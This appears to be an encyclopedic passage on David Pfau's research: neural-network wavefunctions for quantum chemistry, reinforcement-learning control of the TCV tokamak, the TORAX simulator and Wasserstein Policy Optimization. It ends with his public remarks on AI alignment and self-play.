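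The faster program made it practical to study how bicyclobutane turns into butadiene, which can happen by two routes. CCSD(T) wrongly gives the disfavoured route the lower energy barrier, at 21.8 kcal/mol against 40.4 for the favoured one. FermiNet put the barriers at 57.7 for the disfavoured route and 40.2 for the favoured one, close to the 58.6 and 40.4 from diffusion Monte Carlo, a more elaborate sampling method. The experimental value for the favoured route is 40.6, with an uncertainty of 2.5. Much of FermiNet's error in total energy was therefore the same for the different molecular shapes and cancelled when Spencer and colleagues compared them.

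### PauliNet

Jan Hermann, Zeno Schätzle and Frank Noé developed PauliNet at almost the same time as FermiNet. Both put neural networks inside determinants, but PauliNet has more physics built in. For example, it includes the exact shape of the wavefunction's kinks where particles meet, which FermiNet has to learn. PauliNet also has about a tenth as many parameters.

Spencer and colleagues, who developed FermiNet, compared it with PauliNet on cyclobutadiene, a square-like molecule that can switch between two equivalent shapes. FermiNet's total energy was about 44 kcal/mol lower, although PauliNet had trained for fewer steps and may not have finished improving. The energy barrier between the two shapes, which matters more to a chemist, was nearly the same, at 10.3 kcal/mol for FermiNet and 9.9 for PauliNet, both at the high end of the experimental range. Each FermiNet training step required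 roughly five times as much computation, but the team was unsure whether PauliNet was faster because of its built-in physics or its smaller size. Members of both groups, including Hermann and Spencer, later reviewed the field together in *Ab-initio quantum chemistry with neural-network wavefunctions*.

### Psiformer

FermiNet gives all electrons of the same spin equal weight when it averages their streams. But an electron's nearest neighbours usually affect it more than distant electrons do. In *A Self-Attention Ansatz for Ab-initio Quantum Chemistry* (2022), von Glehn, Spencer and Pfau replaced the averages with self-attention, the mechanism used in large language models. Ingrid von Glehn built the network, and Pfau suggested improvements and ran some of the experiments.

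In self-attention, the network calculates three vectors from each electron's stream, a query q, a key k and a value v. Apart from a scaling constant, the information that electron i receives is

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i)}{\sum_m \exp(q_m\cdot k_i)}$$

The weights w_ij depend on the current arrangement, so the network can learn which electrons affect each other most. For two neighbouring benzene molecules, for example, the weights were larger between electrons around the same molecule. Psiformer does not need FermiNet's separate streams for pairs of electrons. Without them it lacks the distances between electrons, so it uses a Jastrow factor with two adjustable parameters to produce the kinks where electrons meet.

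On small molecules, a small Psiformer was more accurate than a large FermiNet with more parameters. The advantage grew with the size of the molecule:

| Molecule | Electrons | Psiformer's energy below FermiNet's (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 42 | 12 |
| Toluene | 50 | 17 |
| Naphthalene | 68 | 34 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 74 | 75 |

More than half of the gain on carbon tetrachloride came from layer normalisation, a standard way to rescale the signals inside a network. On benzene, Psiformer's energy was also lower than the best published result from diffusion Monte Carlo. Psiformer took 1,768 GPU hours, compared with 1,224 for FermiNet.

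Lower total energies did not always give more accurate energy differences. Two benzene molecules attract each other very weakly, with a measured binding energy of about 2.4 kcal/mol. Von Glehn and colleagues calculated this by comparing the pair's total energy close together and 10 ångströms apart. FermiNet gave 2.9 kcal/mol. The two versions of Psiformer gave 0.4 and −3.1, and the negative value would mean that the molecules do not bind. Psiformer's total energies were more than 50 kcal/mol lower than FermiNet's, but its remaining errors differed between the two distances, so they did not cancel. The calculation took more than 10,000 GPU hours with either network.

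### Excited states

Light can lift a molecule's electrons from the ground state to an excited state. Minimising the energy of several wavefunctions separately doesn't find excited states, because every wavefunction converges to the ground state. In *Electronic excited states in deep variational Monte Carlo* (2022), Entwistle, Schätzle and colleagues extended PauliNet by adding a penalty for overlap between states. Penalty methods require choosing the penalty's strength, and if it is too weak, the states can still collapse into each other.

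Pfau, Axelrod and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Computation of Quantum Excited States with Neural Networks*, removed the need for a penalty. Pfau conceived the project, wrote the code and ran the experiments, and *Science* published the work in August 2024. The method treats K states of one molecule as the ground state of a system K times as large. For two states, the enlarged wavefunction is

$$\Psi(X^1,X^2) = \psi_1(X^1)\,\psi_2(X^2) - \psi_2(X^1)\,\psi_1(X^2)$$

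This is the same determinant as before, except that X¹ and X² are now complete arrangements of all the molecule's electrons and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are complete wavefunctions. Ψ is zero everywhere if ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the same, so the two wavefunctions cannot collapse into the same state. The lowest energy of the enlarged system is the sum of the K lowest energies of the molecule, and ordinary variational Monte Carlo can find it.

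At that minimum, each ψ may still be a mixture of the true states. To separate them, the computer evaluates every wavefunction on every arrangement, which gives a K × K matrix **Ψ**, and averages a matrix version of the local energy:

$$\mathbf{E} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\Psi^2}\left[\mathbf{\Psi}^{-1}\hat H\mathbf{\Psi}\right]$$

The trace of **E** is the total energy, and the eigenvalues of **E** are the energies of the individual states. The total energy has the same form as the objective of Spectral Inference Networks, but sampling from Ψ² removes the bias that those networks had to correct with running averages.

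The carbon dimer, a molecule of two carbon atoms, has many excited states close together. With Psiformer, the average error on its first five excitations was 0.004 eV relative to experiment, compared with 0.02 eV for a leading conventional method. Chemical accuracy is 0.043 eV in these units. Pfau and colleagues also tested five larger molecules in which light can excite two electrons at once, a kind of excitation that many methods get badly wrong. They measured the average error against the best available calculations:

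| Molecule | FermiNet error (eV) | Psiformer error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrosomethane | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Butadiene | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Glyoxal | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| Tetrazine | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Cyclopentadienone | 0.092 | 0.066 |

The reference values for the last two molecules are uncertain. For cyclopentadienone, the best calculations differ by 0.10 to 0.15 eV. Both molecules also have many low-lying states with a different total spin, so the team added a term to the Hamiltonian that raised the energies of those states to keep them from interfering with the calculation.

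For benzene's lowest excitation, the error was 0.088 eV with Psiformer, compared with 0.29 eV for PauliNet with its penalty method and an additional correction. Because that comparison changes both the network and the method, the team also ran a penalty method with their own networks on two small molecules, nitroxyl and fluoromethylene. The penalty method's average error was 3.2 eV, compared with 0.25 eV for the new method. However, both methods missed the same state in each molecule from the usual starting point, and both found it from a more random starting point. On formaldehyde, the new method missed one state entirely.

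### Work with Imperial College

Foulkes worked on quantum Monte Carlo long before FermiNet and co-wrote a standard review of the subject in 2001. After FermiNet, he, Pfau and Spencer worked with younger researchers to extend the network beyond ordinary molecules. One of these researchers, Halvard Sutterud of Imperial's physics department, also worked on the excited-states paper. On his website, Pfau gives no start date for his visiting professorship, but the 2023 review with the PauliNet developers lists him under both DeepMind and Imperial.

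In *Discovering Quantum Phase Transitions with Fermionic Neural Networks* (2022), Cassella, Sutterud and colleagues applied FermiNet to a gas of electrons. They found that the gas changed from a liquid-like state to a crystal as its density fell, although FermiNet had no prior information that such a transition existed. With only 27 electrons, however, the transition happened at much too high a density. In 2024, Gino Cassella, Foulkes, Pfau and Spencer included a positron, the electron's antiparticle, and calculated a binding energy with benzene that agreed well with experiment.

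FermiNet worked well for molecules but failed on a superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction because its particles form pairs. Wan Tong Lou and colleagues, including Sutterud, Foulkes, Pfau and Spencer, studied the unitary Fermi gas, a model in which particles attract each other strongly at very short range, and found that the network did not capture the pairing. They changed only how it enforces the sign rule, filling its determinants with functions of pairs of particles with opposite spins instead of orbitals for single particles. The new version was much more accurate with fewer parameters, and the team proved that it can represent everything the original can. In theory, one FermiNet determinant is enough, but the failure shows that a network of practical size may still be unable to learn the right function.

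### Larger systems

The compute needed for a FermiNet or Psiformer training step grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons at the sizes tested so far, and in theory with the fourth power for very large systems. For CCSD(T), it grows with the seventh power. But the comparison is incomplete, because nobody knows how much larger the network must be, or how much longer it must train, to stay equally accurate as molecules grow. Variational Monte Carlo also needs more compute for heavier atoms, rising roughly with the fifth power of the atomic number according to Hermann and colleagues, so researchers often replace the inner electrons with a fixed approximation.

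When Pfau and Spencer updated their article in August 2024, they described Psiformer as the most accurate AI method to date. Researchers in Vienna and Munich have since handled much larger systems. In *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems*, Scherbela, Gao and colleagues (2025) say that neural wavefunctions are usually limited to about 80 electrons with 10,000 GPU hours. In their FiRE ansatz, each electron's stream depends only on other electrons within a fixed distance. When one electron moves, the computer updates only the streams of electrons near its old and new positions. A separate Jastrow factor accounts for longer-range effects. For systems of 200 electrons, FiRE ran 12 to 16 times faster than earlier networks.

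The largest system tested was an iron-sulphur compound with 180 electrons, a model for the enzyme that bacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. A proton can attach to it in several places, and FiRE's energy differences between these positions were, on average, within 0.8 kcal/mol of the best combined estimate from conventional methods, while CCSD(T) was off by 1.5 kcal/mol. FiRE also did better on the pair of benzene molecules that had caused trouble for Psiformer, giving a binding energy within the experimental uncertainty at each of three cutoff distances.

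## Fusion control, reinforcement learning and public comments on AI

Alongside his work on quantum chemistry, Pfau contributed to two large DeepMind projects on nuclear fusion. He was one of 31 co-authors on a 2022 *Nature* paper about controlling a plasma, and one of 14 on TORAX, a plasma simulator. He later led work on a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, which his team tested on the same control problem.

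### Controlling a tokamak

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but also makes it unstable, so any small drift up or down grows quickly unless the magnets correct it.

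Engineers normally calculate the currents in the magnetic coils in advance, then add separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They must redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the separate controllers with one neural network. It takes about 90 sensor readings and the experiment's targets, and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The team tested it on the TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

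The team trained the network entirely in simulation. A designer wrote a reward function that scored how closely the plasma matched its targets, with extra weight on whichever target was furthest off. If the plasma or the coils went outside set limits, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. An actor-critic algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), improved the network by trial and error. The actor had to be small, because on the real machine it had to compute each set of voltages within 50 microseconds. The critic was needed only during training, so the team made it much larger and gave it a memory, which helped it infer the state of the plasma from indirect measurements. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

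A controller that works in simulation can fail on real hardware. To prevent this, the team added realistic delays and sensor noise, and varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between runs. They also penalised the network for entering conditions they knew the simulator modelled badly. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed over to the network, which the team did not adjust further.

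The team aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 cm. The root-mean-square errors were smaller than that in every single-plasma experiment:

| Experiment | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic changes of current, position and shape | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
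| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads escaping particles over several places on the wall | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The network also held two separate plasmas, one above the other, for the full 200 milliseconds of an experiment while raising the current in both. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably do this too, but only after extensive design work. With their method, they had to change only the starting conditions and the reward.

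### TORAX

The simulator calculated the shape and total current of the plasma, but not how heat and current spread inside it. It described the plasma's interior with simple curves, whose parameters the team set at random for each run. For the two-plasma experiment, it ignored pressure. This was enough to control the plasma's shape, but a controller could not learn to improve temperature or fusion power, which the simulator did not calculate. Degrave and colleagues suggested adding this physics in future work.

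DeepMind released the code for its plasma simulator, TORAX, in May 2024, according to an updated version of Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) treats the core of the plasma as nested magnetic surfaces, like the layers of an onion. Heat and particles spread so quickly along each surface that its temperature and density are nearly uniform. The simulator therefore only has to track them along one dimension, ρ, from the centre to the edge.

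It solves four linked equations, for the temperature of the ions, the temperature of the electrons, the density of the electrons and the magnetic flux that determines the current. Without the terms for geometry and for heat carried by moving particles, both temperature equations have the form

$$\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\partial (nT)}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \rho}\left(n\chi\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \rho}\right) + S$$

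Here n is the density, T the temperature and S the heat added or lost. The heat conductivity χ depends mostly on turbulence, which is slow to simulate, so TORAX can estimate χ with a neural network trained on the results of a turbulence code. The equations are hard to solve because χ changes with the temperature.

TORAX is also differentiable, which means it can calculate how the result of each time step would change if an input, such as the heating power, were slightly different. Researchers can use these derivatives to improve a planned experiment gradually instead of trying many settings. The first version could not differentiate a whole simulation at once, but the paper describes how to combine the derivatives from successive steps.

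Citrin and colleagues compared TORAX with RAPTOR, an established simulator. Once the plasma had settled, their results agreed to within about 1%. In a longer test with changing current and heating, the simulated temperatures differed by about 4%. Both tests used fixed values of χ, so they checked the equation solver but not the turbulence model. TORAX simulated 80 seconds of ITER's start-up in 6.5 to 22 seconds, depending on the solver.

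TORAX takes the shape of the magnetic surfaces as an input, so it does not replace the simulator from 2022. The first version kept that shape fixed over time and left out energy lost as radiation. Users also had to set the height and width of the "pedestal", a steep rise in temperature and density that forms near the edge when a strongly heated plasma enters a state called H-mode. TORAX's treatment of the pedestal is still limited. *TokaGrad* (2026) describes a newer simulator whose results were consistent with TORAX for a plasma in the ordinary state, but the comparison left out H-mode because TORAX has no equivalent differentiable model of the transition or of a changing pedestal.

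### Wasserstein Policy Optimization

Coil voltages can take any value within a range, as can the forces in a robot's joints. Reinforcement learning for such problems adjusts a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The critic estimates the action-value function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after that action. Pfau, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, introduced a new way to update the policy, known as WPO. It combines features of two older methods, the classic and deterministic policy gradients. For a policy with adjustable weights θ, the three updates are

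$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Classic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]\\
\text{Deterministic:}\quad & \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\\
\text{WPO:}\quad & \mathcal{F}^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The classic method tries random actions and makes those with high values more likely. It works with any probability distribution, but each trial provides only one number, the action's value. The deterministic method also uses the slope of Q, which shows how to change the action to get more reward. This is more informative when an action has many components, but the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, which makes exploration hard. WPO tries random actions and uses the slope at each one.

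Earlier methods had also combined slopes with random actions, but they relied on writing each action as a smooth function of random noise, which is not possible for every distribution. WPO avoids this by treating probability as a fluid spread over the possible actions. Each part of the fluid flows uphill, in the direction in which Q increases:

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial t} = -\nabla_a\cdot\left(\pi\,\nabla_a Q\right)$$

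This flow is the fastest way to increase the expected reward when policies are compared by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other. A neural network usually cannot follow the flow exactly, so WPO uses the matrix F, the Fisher information, to find the change in weights that follows it most closely. F measures how strongly each weight affects the policy. Kirill Neklyudov and colleagues had derived a very similar update in 2023 for finding the ground states of quantum systems, the problem that FermiNet addresses.

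The simplest example is a policy with one state and one action, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with an adjustable mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ. The quantities in the update are then

$$\nabla_\mu\log\pi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \nabla_a\nabla_\mu\log\pi(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of F cancels the factor of 1/σ², which leaves

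$$\Delta\mu = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,Q'(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q'(a)\right]$$

The mean therefore moves by the average slope of Q over the sampled actions, multiplied in practice by a small step size. For example, if Q(a) = −a²/2, which is highest at zero, the slope at a is −a and the average slope is −μ, so the mean moves towards zero. The deterministic method uses only the slope at μ.

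For a Gaussian policy, the classic update has the same average as WPO's but can be much noisier from sample to sample. If Q is a straight line with slope w, for example, every sample gives WPO exactly w, while the classic estimate varies. With other distributions, even the averages can differ. Pfau and colleagues tried a mixture of two Gaussians on a function with two equally good peaks. WPO learned faster than the classic method and found both peaks, provided the two Gaussians started in symmetrical positions.

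The larger experiments used only Gaussian policies, so they did not test WPO's main theoretical advantage, which is that it works with other distributions. The full matrix F is too large to calculate for a deep network, so the team replaced it with a simple rescaling based on σ. They also added a penalty for changing the policy too quickly. Without the penalty, the policy settled on a single action too early and failed to learn, especially on the fusion task.

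The team compared WPO with three established algorithms, MPO, DDPG and SAC, on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks that range from swinging a pendulum to moving a humanoid with 56 controls. No algorithm was best on every task. WPO came close to the best on nearly all, and made progress with the most complex humanoid, where DDPG and SAC learned nothing. On the simulated dog, WPO reached about the same final reward as the best method but often took longer to get there. The team suspected that WPO has difficulty when an agent cannot observe the full state, since this was true only of the dog.

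To test more complex actions, the team had one agent control up to five humanoids at once, which required up to 105 numbers per action. WPO started learning earlier than the other algorithms, and its lead grew with the number of humanoids, but all the methods eventually performed about equally well.

The fusion task was to control one second of a simulated TCV experiment. WPO earned about the same reward as MPO, the algorithm used in 2022, on the original version of the task, and slightly more on a version that required greater accuracy. WPO's actions became less random during training, while MPO's stayed about as random as they were at the start. The team did not try WPO on the real tokamak. WPO also needs a formula for the probability of each action, which some flexible policies lack. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies this restriction in earlier methods of this kind.

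### Public comments on AI

Pfau also comments on AI on social media. His Bluesky profile includes the line "Views my own, unfortunately." Daniel Bashir, who interviewed him for the Gradient podcast in 2024, titled the opening segment "David Pfau the 'critic'", although most of the two-hour conversation was about research.

One of Pfau's posts concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It appears to respond to the announcement of a May 2025 paper arguing that AI safety should focus on preventing disagreements from turning into conflicts. Pfau traced the idea of alignment to a community whose members "thought you could solve morals like it was a CS problem set" and praised the "more nuanced take".

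Pfau's description has some support. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, calling alignment "a technical problem". But a problem can be technical without requiring anyone to solve morality. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* defines the main difficulty as supervision. Current methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and people will not be able to do that reliably once models are more capable than they are. This would be a problem even if everyone agreed on morals, so it is a good reply to the idea that alignment depends on solving ethics. But it does not address Pfau's claim about the field's origins, and people would still have to decide which goals an AI should pursue.

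The other comment is about self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Bashir's interview notes link to a post whose writer wants people to stop saying that "we can just get around the data limitations of LLMs with self-play". Bashir gave no author or date, but he listed the post next to Pfau's essay "On Slow Research", so the post is probably Pfau's and from July 2024 or earlier.

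The best counter-evidence comes from training on tasks with checkable answers. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and a program rewards the correct attempts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?* explains that this could reduce the need for human examples, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can learn from that success and move on to harder problems. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train R1-Zero, whose accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

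The model has no opponent and its reward comes from an outside check, so this is not self-play. It shows that models can improve without more human-written solutions, but not that self-play is enough. There has also been some progress on self-play. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes how a small language model can improve by competing against itself without additional data, though the model had already learned from a large amount of text. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who built systems that play poker and Diplomacy, has said that self-play works for two-player games with a clear winner but is "so much harder to use in real world domains", according to Amplify Partners' *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents*.
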